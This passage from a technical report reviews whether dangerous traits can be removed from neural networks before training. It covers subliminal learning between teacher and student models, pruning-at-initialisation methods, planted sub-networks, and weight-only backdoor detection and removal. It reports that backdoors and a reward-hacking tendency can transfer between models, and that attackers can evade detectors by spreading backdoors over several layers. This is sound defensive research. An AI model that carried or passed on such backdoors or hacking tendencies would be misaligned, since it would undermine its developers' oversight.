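The toy network shows why both models need the same starting weights. Suppose it has an untrained second output, 0.4h₂. The teacher takes one training step towards the answer 1 for the input (0, 1), with a learning rate of 0.1. This raises the weight 0.9 to about 0.926, which raises the second output for the input (1, 1) from 0.160 to 0.170.

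A student with the original weights now learns only to match that 0.170. With a learning rate of 1, its first step raises its 0.9 weight to about 0.904. This moves its main output for (0, 1) from 0.630 to 0.633, closer to the answer the teacher was learning, although the student was never trained on that input.

If one weight in the student's draw had been different, making its second output 0.5h₂, that output would have started at 0.200. Matching the teacher would then require lowering the weight 0.9, which would make the answer for (0, 1) worse. The gap between the student's and teacher's second outputs would mostly reflect their different draws, not what the teacher had learned.

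The theorem covers one step, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora found that 78% of the student's steps still moved it toward better digit recognition, but only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 between the gradients for imitation and digit recognition. When they removed the part of each step that helped with digits, accuracy dropped to 10% while imitation continued as before. This is good causal evidence that the ability builds up through many small changes. However, they used labelled digits to calculate the helpful part, so the intervention requires knowing which trait to block.

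A defence that needs no such labels was much less effective. It adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model's outputs and gradually removes the penalty during training. With this defence, Kitkana and Arora's students still reached 49%.

### A proposed link to lottery tickets

One proposed explanation for these results, based on lottery tickets, is that shared initial weights lead the teacher and student to use the same small set of connections, the "winning ticket". The teacher would store its trait in these connections, and the student's gradients would act mainly on the same ones as it imitates the teacher. The explanation also uses mode connectivity, the finding that a path of low error can connect separately trained networks. If error stays low along the straight line from the student's weights to the teacher's, the student can move along that line in small steps.

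This is only a conjecture, but researchers could test it, for example by redrawing part of the student's initial weights, or by applying the teacher's mask to a network with new random weights to see whether the transfer returns. The existing evidence gives it limited support. The theorem applies to all the weights at once, so it doesn't need a sparse set of them. Grosse and Backes's results also show that starting from the same initial weights doesn't guarantee the same ticket.

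Mode connectivity fits the digit experiment better, because LeNet, a similar small network, was stable from initialisation in the instability test. Teacher and student language models may well share a low-loss valley, but they start as copies of a trained model, so their shared training could be the reason.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that the signal is widely distributed, at least in language models. They trained students to match only a few randomly chosen numbers out of the 3,584 in the teacher's internal state. With two to five numbers, the students still named the cat in 50% to 63% of replies. The result doesn't refute the ticket proposal, because these numbers are activations rather than weights. But a trait confined to a few places would probably not transfer through so few randomly chosen numbers.

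*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a related explanation that doesn't involve tickets. It treats the teacher as essentially a random network when it generates the data. The bias changes the numbers in ways that have no meaning outside that network, and only a student with similar internal structures can connect those changes to the same bias. Training on similar data alone doesn't produce such structures, so the two networks have to start out very similar. The explanation also accounts for earlier findings that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal.

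### Transfer without shared initial weights

Tang and colleagues tested more directly which parts of a shared history matter. To replace the faulty models, they retrained Pythia-160M with different initial weights. They also used OLMo, another open family of language models. They gave teachers a preference for an animal and trained students on numbers the teachers generated. The table shows how many students preferred the animal more strongly than every control student, and the median gain in the animal's probability among those students.

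| What teacher and student share | Pythia students above all controls | Median gain | OLMo students above all controls | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Initial weights, but not data | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

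"Data" means the order of the training text for Pythia and the text itself for OLMo. Tang and colleagues found statistically significant transfer in every row, and also between Pythia and OLMo models, so transfer does not require shared initial weights. Sharing them helped noticeably in Pythia, more than sharing the data order did, but in OLMo it gave no advantage over sharing the text.

The largest drop in both families is between the first row and the second, so most of the effect is lost when two models start from the same random weights but train differently. Tang and colleagues also retrained Pythia-160M on different hardware, from its original starting weights and with the data in the original order. Transfer between this copy and the original was only about as strong as transfer between models trained with different data orders. Small numerical differences during training seem to have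 removed most of the advantage.

The experiment was designed to detect transfer, and its figures are a less reliable guide to how much transfer occurred. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required long fine-tuning that damaged the student's general language ability.

Transfer also develops during pre-training. In the Pythia models it was weak at the earlier checkpoints, starting from step 25,000, and rose sharply later. Transfer was therefore not best in the models that had moved least from their shared random weights, as one would expect if those weights carried the trait directly. Both the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one came from training. These abilities could develop at different times, so some checkpoints were better at passing on preferences than at acquiring them.

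Part of the signal is in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with randomly ordered ones in which each number appeared about as often as in the teacher's output. These kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. The claim that shuffling destroys the signal therefore doesn't hold for every model.

In another version, students learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for the next word. Sharing a model with the teacher then gave students no consistent advantage. But these lists include probabilities for animal names, which makes the transfer easier to explain. One test between two sizes of Pythia used only the teacher's most likely next words. When the researchers excluded animal names, almost no transfer remained from the smaller model to the larger.

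Other work disputes how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains it in language models through steering vectors, lists of numbers that shift a model's internal signals in a particular direction. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices instead of the original weights. The same paper reports that the effect weakened or vanished when the student's general instructions changed between fine-tuning and testing. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that biasing the teacher through its instructions produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models.

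Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that transfer is typically absent when all the weights can change freely, and that low-rank adaptation or explicit penalties can make it strong. When Tang and colleagues trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, they got no transfer with the more common AdamW method at any of the eight learning rates they tried, but they did get it with plain gradient descent. The title of the LoRA paper is therefore an overstatement, though the effect clearly depends on the details of fine-tuning.

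### Encoding a trait and causing it

In subliminal learning, the trait never comes from the random initial weights. The digit teacher learns to read digits from labelled images, and would do so from practically any initial weights. The initial weights affect how this ability shows up in the three unused outputs, and so whether a particular student can pick it up. They shape how the network encodes the trait, but early removal would work only if they had the much stronger influence of determining whether the network has the trait at all.

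*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that subliminal learning can also transfer more worrying traits, including a backdoor and a tendency to hack in a simulated task, although the effect is sensitive to the set-up. This is a reason to be careful about training on the output of other models. But the student acquires these traits from the teacher's data, after an inspection of its random initial weights would have ended.

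Evidence for early removal would require researchers to train networks from many random draws of the initial weights, repeat each draw with several data orders, and check whether the same draws consistently produced a dangerous behaviour. The seed studies described here measured accuracy, stereotypes and harmless preferences instead. Even a positive result would identify bad draws but not the bad weights within them, and a developer who knew a draw was bad could simply take another one.

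## Choosing which weights to remove before training

A developer who wants to keep a network's random initial weights and remove only the dangerous part needs a rule for choosing which weights to remove. Engineers have proposed several rules for pruning at initialisation, mainly to save computation by training a small network from the start. None was designed for safety, but they are a good test of how much can be learned from untrained weights. If a rule can't identify the weights that matter for an ordinary task, even with labelled examples, it is unlikely to identify those that matter for a hidden danger.

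### SNIP and GraSP

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, attached an imaginary switch to every connection, with the value 1 when the connection is present and 0 when a mask removes it. The exact way to measure a connection's importance would be to turn its switch off and see how the loss changes, but this takes a separate run for every weight. SNIP uses the derivative of the loss with respect to the switch, which one forward and one backward pass give for all connections at once. Because the switch multiplies the weight, the score is the size of the weight times its gradient:

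s = |θ · ∂L/∂θ|

The whole method has four steps.

1. Take a batch of labelled training examples. Lee and colleagues used 100 for the MNIST digits and 128 for the CIFAR-10 photographs.
2. Run the untrained network on the batch and compute every weight's score.
3. Keep the weights with the highest scores and mask the rest.
4. Train what is left in the usual way.

The vertical bars denote absolute value, so SNIP keeps connections that strongly affect the loss, whether they raise or lower it. Lee and colleagues reasoned that training can make an influential connection useful even if it is harmful at first. On MNIST, a network with 95% of its weights removed misclassified 1.6% of test images, compared with 1.7% for the full network. With 98% removed, the error rate rose to 2.4%.

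Wang, Zhang and Grosse (2020), in *Picking Winning Tickets Before Training by Preserving Gradient Flow*, objected that an untrained network does no better than chance, so there is little point in preserving its loss. A connection may barely affect the loss and still be an important route for gradients. Their method, GraSP, tries to preserve the size of the gradient g, because a small training step lowers the loss by roughly the learning rate times ‖g‖². Its score is

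s = −θ · (Hg)

where H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how changing one weight affects the gradients of the others. The score estimates, up to a constant factor, how much ‖g‖² would grow if the weight were gone. GraSP therefore removes the weights with the highest scores. Like SNIP, it prunes in a single round and needs a batch of real, labelled data.

A network with one input and two paths shows how much depends on that batch. The first path has the weights 0.5 and 2, and the second has −0.2 and 1:

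y = 2 · max(0, 0.5x) + 1 · max(0, −0.2x)

Positive inputs use only the first path and negative inputs use only the second, so SNIP keeps whichever path the batch uses. Suppose the loss is half the squared error. If the batch is the single input 1 and the right answer is 0, SNIP gives each weight on the first path a score of 1.0 and each weight on the second path a score of 0. If the batch is the single input −1 and the right answer is 1, each weight on the first path scores 0 and each weight on the second scores 0.16.

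If the right answer for the input 1 were 2 instead of 0, the output would be too low instead of too high. SNIP's scores would stay the same, but GraSP's would change. With the answer 0, the weights on the first path score −4.5 and −8.25, so GraSP keeps them. With the answer 2, they score 4.0 and 0.25, and GraSP removes the only path that responds to the input, because removing it makes the answer worse and so produces a larger gradient. Wang and colleagues recognised that the gradient can grow simply because the loss does, and they soften the network's predictions to reduce this effect.

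### SynFlow and the signs of the weights

For SynFlow, which uses an all-ones input instead of real data, Tanaka and colleagues define the total flow R in a plain network as the sum of the outputs when every weight takes its absolute value. The score of a weight is

s = |θ| · ∂R/∂|θ|

A weight's SynFlow score is the combined strength of all the paths that run through it. In the two-path network, the first path has a strength of 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 and the second has a strength of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so their total, R, is 1.2. Both weights on the first path score 1.0 and both on the second score 0.2, so SynFlow keeps the first path.

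Tanaka and colleagues proved that the scores in every layer add up to the same total, which is 1.2 here. A layer with many weights therefore has a low average score, and pruning in a single round can empty it. SNIP and GraSP have nearly the same weakness, since their scores follow a similar pattern. SynFlow avoids it by recalculating its scores between rounds. As a large layer shrinks, fewer weights share its total, so their scores rise relative to those in other layers.

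Taking absolute values discards the signs of the weights. The table shows what happens to the two-path network when one sign changes at a time.

| First path | Second path | Path scores | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 2 | −0.2, 1 | 1.0 and 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5, −2 | −0.2, 1 | 1.0 and 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| −0.5, 2 | −0.2, 1 | 1.0 and 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5, 2 | 0.2, 1 | 1.0 and 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
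| 0.5, 2 | −0.2, −1 | 1.0 and 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

The five networks compute different functions, but SynFlow gives them identical scores and keeps the first path in each. If a positive output means "approve this request", the first network approves a request that the second refuses. Common ways of drawing initial weights make positive and negative signs equally likely, so a harmful network is as likely to be drawn as its mirror image. SynFlow gives both the same scores, as does any other rule that uses only the sizes of the weights.

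### How accurate the pruned networks are

Tanaka and colleagues tested SynFlow on twelve combinations of networks and image datasets. It consistently did better than SNIP and GraSP when fewer than about one weight in 30 remained. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) compared the methods at more moderate sparsities, where pruning after training does not reduce accuracy.

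SNIP and SynFlow could remove up to 59% of the weights of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 before its accuracy fell below the full network's. Random pruning could remove 20%, and removing the smallest weights after training could reach 93.1%. For ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the limits were 89.3% for SNIP, 79% for SynFlow, 20% for random pruning and 96.5% for pruning after training. When pruned before training, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 kept their full accuracy only at sparsities low enough for random pruning to preserve it too. Pruning after training could remove 73.8% of ResNet-20's weights and 67.2% of ResNet-50's without loss of accuracy.

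Removing weights before training reduces accuracy much more on harder problems. On ImageNet, a full ResNet-50 reached 76.2% accuracy. With 80% of the weights removed before training, SNIP reached 71.2% and GraSP 71.0%. With 90% removed, SNIP reached 65.7% and GraSP 67.0%.

Some earlier results looked better because their baselines were weak. Lee and colleagues reported that removing 97% of VGG-16's weights slightly raised its accuracy, from 91.7% to 92.0%. When Frankle and colleagues repeated this with a better-trained full network, the pruned network's accuracy was almost the same, at 92.1%, but the full network reached 93.6%.

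Removing the smallest random weights was surprisingly competitive. On VGG-16, it was never more than 0.4 percentage points below the best method. Frankle and colleagues traced its success to how the weights are usually initialized. Their spread varies from layer to layer, so this method prunes some layers more heavily than others. When the researchers gave every layer the same spread, the method did no better than random pruning. SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow still worked, so they at least don't depend on this variation in spread.

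### Shuffled masks and redrawn weights

A method may reach good accuracy by finding how many weights to remove from each layer, even if it doesn't find the right ones. Frankle and colleagues tested this by shuffling each mask within its layers. For example, if SNIP removed 40 of the 100 weights in a layer, the shuffled mask removed 40 at random. They also kept the original mask but drew new initial values for the surviving weights.

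Neither change reduced accuracy for SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow or magnitude pruning at initialisation, but both reduce it when the mask comes from a trained network. The early masks were therefore useful only for the share of weights they removed from each layer, and their choice of individual weights within a layer did not contribute to accuracy.

Shuffling raised SynFlow's accuracy on ResNet-20 and ResNet-18 at very high sparsity, because SynFlow tends to remove whole units. Once a unit loses an outgoing weight, its incoming weights lie on fewer paths and score lower, so SynFlow is likely to remove them next. At the highest sparsities where pruning after training did not reduce accuracy, SynFlow removed 52% of VGG-16's units and 69% of ResNet-18's, compared with 11% and 32% for SNIP.

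In a third test, Frankle and colleagues inverted each ranking, so that the method removed the weights it normally keeps. Accuracy fell for SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning, presumably because inverting a ranking also changes how many weights the method removes from each layer. GraSP did equally well with its ranking inverted, which casts doubt on the idea that it works by preserving gradients.

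Frankle and colleagues did not identify why the early masks behave this way. Later work, including *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (2021), took up the question. A related 2020 paper by Su and colleagues is subtitled "Random tickets can win the jackpot". A random ticket is made by fixing the share of weights to remove from each layer and choosing those weights at random.

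These tests count against using such a method to locate a dangerous sub-network. If a mask works just as well after shuffling, the method hasn't located anything smaller than a layer. However, the tests measured only overall accuracy. Two masks with equal accuracy might still produce networks that behave differently on rare inputs, as networks from different seeds do.

### Waiting until training has begun

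The fault could lie in the scoring rules or in the untrained weights. To find out which, Frankle and colleagues trained each network for a while, pruned it, and then trained it again for the full schedule. Random pruning gave the same accuracy however long the network had trained first, so extra training alone didn't help. SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning did better the later they were applied, and shuffling their masks or redrawing the weights increasingly reduced accuracy. The same rules can therefore identify individual weights later in training but not at the start, which suggests that the untrained weights are the main problem.

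Good sub-networks exist much earlier in training than simple pruning rules can find them. Frankle and colleagues got good results by applying masks from a completed training run to weights from step 1,000 or 2,000. Magnitude pruning without those masks improved slowly when applied later in training, and it reached the same accuracy only at step 25,000 for ResNet-20, 26,000 for VGG-16 and 36,000 for ResNet-18, or 40% to 46% of the way through the training schedule.

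Haoran You and colleagues (2020) proposed a compromise called early-bird tickets, which they take from the network after it has trained for a short time. Their method removes whole channels instead of single weights, after about 20 passes over the training data. Frankle and colleagues therefore didn't compare it directly with the other methods, which prune before the first pass. Twenty passes would be an eighth of the training schedule they used for CIFAR-10. Early-bird tickets can save computation, but they can't be used to remove a danger before the network has learned anything.

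### Searching for a planted sub-network

When a pruning method fails on a real dataset, it is hard to know whether the method was poor or no better sub-network existed. In *Plant 'n' Seek*, Fischer and Burkholz (2021) removed this ambiguity by hiding a small network of known quality in a large random one.

Copying the small network in unchanged would make it easy to spot, because a network with few connections needs larger weights than the random ones around it. To make the planted weights look much like the others, Fischer and Burkholz look for the random unit that best resembles each unit they want to hide, allowing for a change of scale. Suppose the unit to hide has weights 0.9 and −0.6, and a random unit has 0.2 and −0.1. Multiplying the random weights by 4.8 gives 0.96 and −0.48, which is fairly close. The program therefore replaces the random weights with 0.9/4.8 and −0.6/4.8, or about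 0.19 and −0.13, and corrects for the factor of 4.8 in the next layer.

The experiments used three small tasks. In Circle, the network sorts points into four classes by their distance from a centre. In Helix, it turns one number into a position on a three-dimensional spiral. In ReLU, it computes max(0, x). A single path of positive weights is enough for ReLU, and in a network five layers deep, one random path in 32 has only positive weights. A perfect sub-network for this task is therefore almost certain to exist without being planted.

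With one round of scoring and no prior training, SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow, magnitude pruning and random pruning all found trainable sub-networks for the Circle and ReLU tasks with up to about 90% of the weights removed. All five failed on Helix, and all failed at the planted network's sparsity. None found a sub-network that worked without training, although the planted sub-networks did. The main cause of the failures was layer-collapse, which affected even SynFlow at extreme sparsity after the recommended hundred rounds. Using noise-free data barely helped.

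Fischer and Burkholz then alternated training and pruning for ten rounds, as in iterative magnitude pruning. They also tested edge-popup, which learns a supermask.

| Method | Result after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | Much sparser trainable sub-networks for Circle, and moderately sparse ones for Helix |
| SNIP | Much sparser trainable sub-networks for Circle, and moderately sparse ones for Helix |
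| SynFlow | The best overall, matching the planted network's accuracy and sparsity on Circle |
| GraSP | Poor, with layer-collapse in the early rounds |
| Edge-popup | A sub-network for Circle that worked without training at 50% sparsity, or at 90% when the mask shrank gradually, but none for Helix or ReLU |

Finally, Fischer and Burkholz planted a trained sub-network with 1% of the weights in VGG-16, but edge-popup didn't recover it. They conclude that the limits they observed are probably faults of the algorithms, since the networks certainly contained better sub-networks.

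Fischer and Burkholz judged whether a search had "recovered" a planted sub-network by the accuracy of what it returned, not by whether it returned the planted weights. SynFlow may therefore have succeeded on Circle by finding a different sub-network that was as accurate. Finding a dangerous sub-network would be harder, because these methods had examples of the task and a network that certainly contained a solution. Even so, without training they couldn't find a solution as sparse as the planted one.

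### Learning the whole mask at once

Arora and Teuscher attribute part of the failure to scoring weights one at a time. They tested how well SNIP preserves the loss and GraSP preserves the gradient, as each was designed to do, on an untrained VGG-16. At high sparsity, masks from iterative magnitude pruning usually preserved both better, and removing the smallest weights sometimes did too.

Their alternative, Concrete Ticket Search, learns a probability α of keeping each weight, as Zhou and colleagues did for supermasks. To let gradients through, it multiplies each weight during the search by a number between 0 and 1:

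s = σ((log(α/(1 − α)) + ε) / τ)

Here ε is random noise, τ is the temperature, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. For example, with α = 0.9, ε = −1 and τ = 0.5, s is about 0.92, so the weight keeps about 92% of its value. Lower temperatures push s closer to 0 or 1. Gradient descent can then account for how weights work together. A second term in the objective holds the average probability at the intended share. At the end, the program keeps the weights with the highest probabilities. The most successful version chooses the mask that best reproduces the outputs of the unpruned network.

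The table compares methods on ResNet-20 and CIFAR-10 with 1.44% of the weights left. The last column shows whether the mask passes checks like the shuffling and redrawing tests. Passing means that the individual weights matter.

| Method | Test accuracy | Computation, in passes over the training data | Individual weights matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraSP | 62.59% | 160 | No |
| SNIP | 67.73% | 160 | No |
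| SynFlow | 70.18% | 161 | No |
| Gem-Miner | 77.89% | 320 | Yes |
| Concrete Ticket Search | 80.26% | 320 | Yes |
| Iterative magnitude pruning with rewinding | 80.90% | 3,058 | Yes |

The last two methods had the advantage of starting from briefly trained weights. Arora and Teuscher's search outperforms iterative magnitude pruning only at higher sparsities. With 99.3% of the weights removed, the search reached 74.0% accuracy in 7.9 minutes, while iterative magnitude pruning reached 68.3% in 95.2 minutes.

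Gem-Miner, an earlier method, is the most relevant to early removal. Like edge-popup, it learns a mask over the random initial weights, but it doesn't fix the share of weights kept in each layer. Its result shows that the choice of individual weights at initialisation can matter, so the failures of SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow don't prove that untrained weights are interchangeable. But finding the mask takes about as much computation as training the network afterwards, and it requires labelled examples of the task. Arora and Teuscher also note that Gem-Miner's settings are hard to tune.

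### The information a mask holds about the data

Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, offer a theoretical reason why good masks are hard to find before training. They propose counting the information in the mask as part of the size of the network. Up to logarithmic factors, the effective number of parameters is

p_eff = (number of weights kept) + I(m; D)

where I(m; D) is the mutual information between the mask m and the training data D, measured in bits. It is the amount by which knowing the data reduces one's uncertainty about the mask. For SynFlow it is zero, because its mask doesn't depend on the data at all.

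The theorem concerns networks that memorise noise. Suppose there are n training examples with d input numbers each, and that part of each label is random noise with variance σ². A network whose average squared training error is below σ² must have fitted some of the noise. If its error is at most σ² − ε, then with high probability

Lip(f) ≥ C · ε · √(nd / p_eff)

where C stands for constants and logarithmic terms. Lip(f), the Lipschitz constant, is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input changes. A network with few effective parameters can therefore fit noisy data only by being jagged, so that small changes in an input may change the answer a lot. The proof relies on the fact that fitting noise means correlating with it. A smooth function chosen with little information about the data is unlikely to correlate with its noise by chance.

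In a network with a million weights, a SynFlow mask that keeps 5% of them gives a p_eff of about 50,000. Any mask with that sparsity can hold at most about 286,000 bits, so one that depended on the data as much as possible would raise p_eff to about 336,000 and reduce the bound on Lip(f) by a factor of 2.6. This simple calculation leaves out a logarithmic factor that multiplies the number of weights kept. If that factor were 10, the two values of p_eff would be 500,000 and 786,000, and the bound would fall by a factor of only 1.25.

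Kumar and colleagues argue that iterative magnitude pruning produces masks that contain a lot of information about the data, while pruning at initialisation produces masks that contain little or none. This would explain why winning tickets exist but are hard to find without a lot of computation. Trying every mask on the data doesn't avoid the problem, because the winning mask would then contain information from all those trials.

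The mutual information couldn't be measured directly in networks of useful size, so the experiments tested how much noisy training data the pruned networks could memorise. At the same sparsity, networks from iterative magnitude pruning memorised more than those from SNIP, GraSP or SynFlow. Lee and colleagues had similarly found that a network with 99% of its weights removed by SNIP could learn the correct MNIST labels but couldn't memorise random ones. Both results fit the theory, though a network might also memorise more just because it is easier to train.

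The step from the theorem to pruning is an argument rather than a proof. The theorem limits smoothness, not accuracy, and its condition is necessary but not sufficient. For example, copying the data into the mask would raise p_eff without improving the network. The theorem also assumes that the network fits noise, which image classifiers often do after many passes over the same pictures. Kumar and colleagues say it doesn't cover recent language models, which are trained on each piece of text only once, although they suspect that similar results hold. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods such as Gem-Miner, which put information into the mask by learning it from data.

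### Masks aimed at one behaviour

None of these researchers tried to remove one specific behaviour, so the implications for early removal are an inference from their results.

A rule that uses only the random weights produces the same mask whether the goal is to prevent help with pathogens or help with chess. As with a supermask, information about which behaviour to remove has to come from examples or a description. Little information may be needed, since choosing one of a thousand known circuits takes only about ten bits, far less than the masks in Kumar and colleagues' theorem could hold.

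SNIP seems to offer a way to use dangerous examples. Lee and colleagues gave it batches containing only one kind of digit and plotted the surviving connections in the first layer. A batch of zeros produced a picture of a zero. One could therefore score the weights on dangerous examples and remove the highest-scoring ones, as researchers have done with trained language models.

Removing the high-scoring connections from an untrained network probably wouldn't remove a circuit. A first-layer connection's score is its weight times the brightness of its pixel times a gradient, so every connection from a pixel that is 0 throughout the batch scores 0. The high-scoring connections would form a picture of a zero in almost any random network, because the picture comes from the images. Removing them would mainly stop the network from using part of the image, which it also needs for recognising an eight.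 In a language model, the equivalent mask would tend to block words that occur in dangerous examples, and most of those words also occur in harmless text.

A different problem with learning the mask is that an untrained network has no behaviour to keep or remove, because its outputs are essentially random on both harmless and dangerous inputs. One could change Arora and Teuscher's objective so that the sub-network matches the full network's outputs on harmless inputs and departs from them on dangerous ones, but the search would become useful only after enough training for the network to respond differently to the two.

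Even if a mask removes the weights that would have produced an unwanted behaviour, the network might learn that behaviour with the weights that remain. ResNet-18 learned its task just as well after SNIP had removed 89.3% of its weights, and the same may be true of unwanted behaviours.

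## Finding a dangerous circuit from the weights alone

On the strict reading of Conjecture's question, an inspector may look at a network's weights but not run it. Inspecting the weights sometimes works on trained networks, because training leaves traces in them. Most of the evidence comes from research on backdoors, since researchers who plant a backdoor know which networks contain one and can count how often a detector is right.

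### Detectors that learn from other networks

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started the largest project of this kind, TrojAI, in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how test teams trained large collections of networks, planted backdoors in some, and challenged other teams to build programs that could identify the backdoored ones.

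In one weight-analysis approach, a program summarises each network's layers with simple statistics, such as the largest weight, the mean, the spread, and the singular values (which measure how strongly a layer can stretch its input). An ordinary classifier then learns from labelled examples which summaries are associated with backdoors. Another team gave a linear classifier the weights themselves, after subtracting those of a reference network and selecting the 1,000 most informative.

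The table shows the area under the curve (AUC) for both methods. The AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | Summary statistics | Linear classifier on weights |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 |
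| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Summary statistics also reached 0.99 in two rounds on malware detectors, but only 0.72 in a third. In the object detection round, the best competing method reached 0.93, so those backdoors were detectable even though the linear classifier did no better than chance.

Most of the TrojAI networks were fine-tuned from a shared pre-trained network, so they are easy to compare weight by weight. Networks trained from different random starting weights are harder to compare, because the same computation can end up in differently numbered units. If the toy network's units h₁ and h₂ trade places, its first-layer weights change from (0.6, −0.8, −0.5, 0.9) to (−0.5, 0.9, 0.6, −0.8), but its outputs stay the same. Sorting the weights from lowest to highest turns both lists into (−0.8, −0.5, 0.6, 0.9). Reese and colleagues report how much sorting helped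 the linear classifier.

| Networks | Starting point | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | Random weights | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Random weights | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Random weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | Random weights | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| ResNet, street scenes | Pre-trained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
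| Vision transformer, street scenes | Pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The tests on networks trained from random weights used only about 25 held-out networks at a time, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the pattern makes sense, because sorting discards each weight's position, which is useful only when all the networks started from the same weights. On small networks trained to recognise clothing, the sorted classifier needed only 20 example networks to exceed 0.95, and it still worked when the test networks had a different kind of trigger.

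These detectors are poorly suited to the dangers that motivate early removal. They require labelled examples of dangerous networks, and nobody has such a collection for deceptive agents. They also give only a suspicion score and don't recover the trigger. Clean networks can cause false alarms because some learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that work much like a backdoor.

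Detection also became less accurate as the networks grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. Reese and colleagues caution that larger networks yield more features, so the detector needs more training examples. They still conclude that weight analysis gets much worse on large, complex networks, and they describe backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem.

Some methods that the programme classed as weight analysis also use inputs. One team replaced the raw weights with their gradients on inputs that might contain the trigger. The AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.90 for image classifiers and from 0.67 to 0.91 for detectors of malicious PDF files, but the method scored only 0.51, about chance, on a harder object detection round. Methods based on the Hessian of the training loss also need examples, because the loss is computed from them. Only the statistics and classifiers that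 use the stored weights alone would satisfy Conjecture's condition.

### Pruning channels that react too strongly

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, went further and removed backdoors using only the weights of the network in question. A small trigger has to produce a large change in the output, so they expected some channels in a backdoored image classifier to be unusually sensitive to their input. A channel's Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity, and its weights give an upper limit on it:

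limit for channel k in layer l = σ(W_k) · σ(W⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) · … · σ(W⁽¹⁾)

Here W_k contains the channel's own weights, the other matrices belong to the earlier layers, and σ is the most that a matrix can stretch an input. The earlier layers contribute the same factor to every channel in layer l, so the method only has to compare the values of σ(W_k). It removes every channel whose value exceeds μ + u · s, where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the layer's values and the user chooses u.

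Suppose a layer has 64 channels, of which 63 have the value 1.0 and one has the value 3.0. The average is about 1.03 and the standard deviation about 0.25. With u = 3, the cut-off is 1.78, and the method removes only the outlier.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 with seven kinds of backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the triggers worked on 98.7% of images before pruning and 2.8% afterwards, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 94.0% to 93.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, the triggers' success rate fell from 97.5% to 1.9% and accuracy from 63.4% to 62.4%. The calculation took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor. After treatment with four competing methods, which all had access to some clean images, the triggers still worked more often on average on both datasets.

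The method was weakest against a backdoor that generates a different trigger for each image, which still worked on about 10% of CIFAR-10 images and 9% of Tiny ImageNet images. The best value of u also varied. Zheng and colleagues generally recommend 3 to 4, but they used 3 on one dataset and 5 on the other, and the best value for a VGG-16 was about 9. They tested only convolutional image classifiers. Reese and colleagues warn that attackers can adapt by spreading a backdoor over several layers.

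This is the clearest success for weight-only removal, but it depends on how training has changed the channels. In an untrained layer, the program draws every channel's weights from the same distribution, so the channels that exceed the cut-off do so by chance. If the channels' values roughly follow a bell curve, a cut-off of three standard deviations would remove about one channel in 700. Removing those channels before training gives no protection against a backdoor that the training data will later create.

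### Reading a computation from the weights

Mechanistic interpretability offers another possible use for weights. The max(0, …) step usually gets in the way, because whether a unit is active depends on the input. A bilinear layer has no such step. Each unit calculates two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them:

output = (w · x)(v · x) = xᵀBx,  where B = ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ)

With w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), the output is (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), or x₁² − x₂². We can tell from the weights alone that the first input raises the output and the second lowers it, whether the inputs are positive or negative. In a larger layer, the eigenvectors of B are the input patterns that raise or lower the output most. Finding them requires no forward pass, but the method works only for networks with bilinear layers. The inspector must also know what the inputs stand for. In an untrained layer, the patterns are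 random directions.

Parameter decomposition splits a trained network's weights into a sum of simpler components, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. Identifying those few requires running the network on examples, so the method doesn't meet the strict condition of using the weights alone.

### A symmetry in the random weights

The following argument is original to this report. A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it has a list of weights for each one. Before training, every token's list is drawn at random from the same distribution. Swapping two tokens' lists therefore gives another set of initial weights that was equally likely to be drawn. The new network processes each of the two tokens as the old one processed the other.

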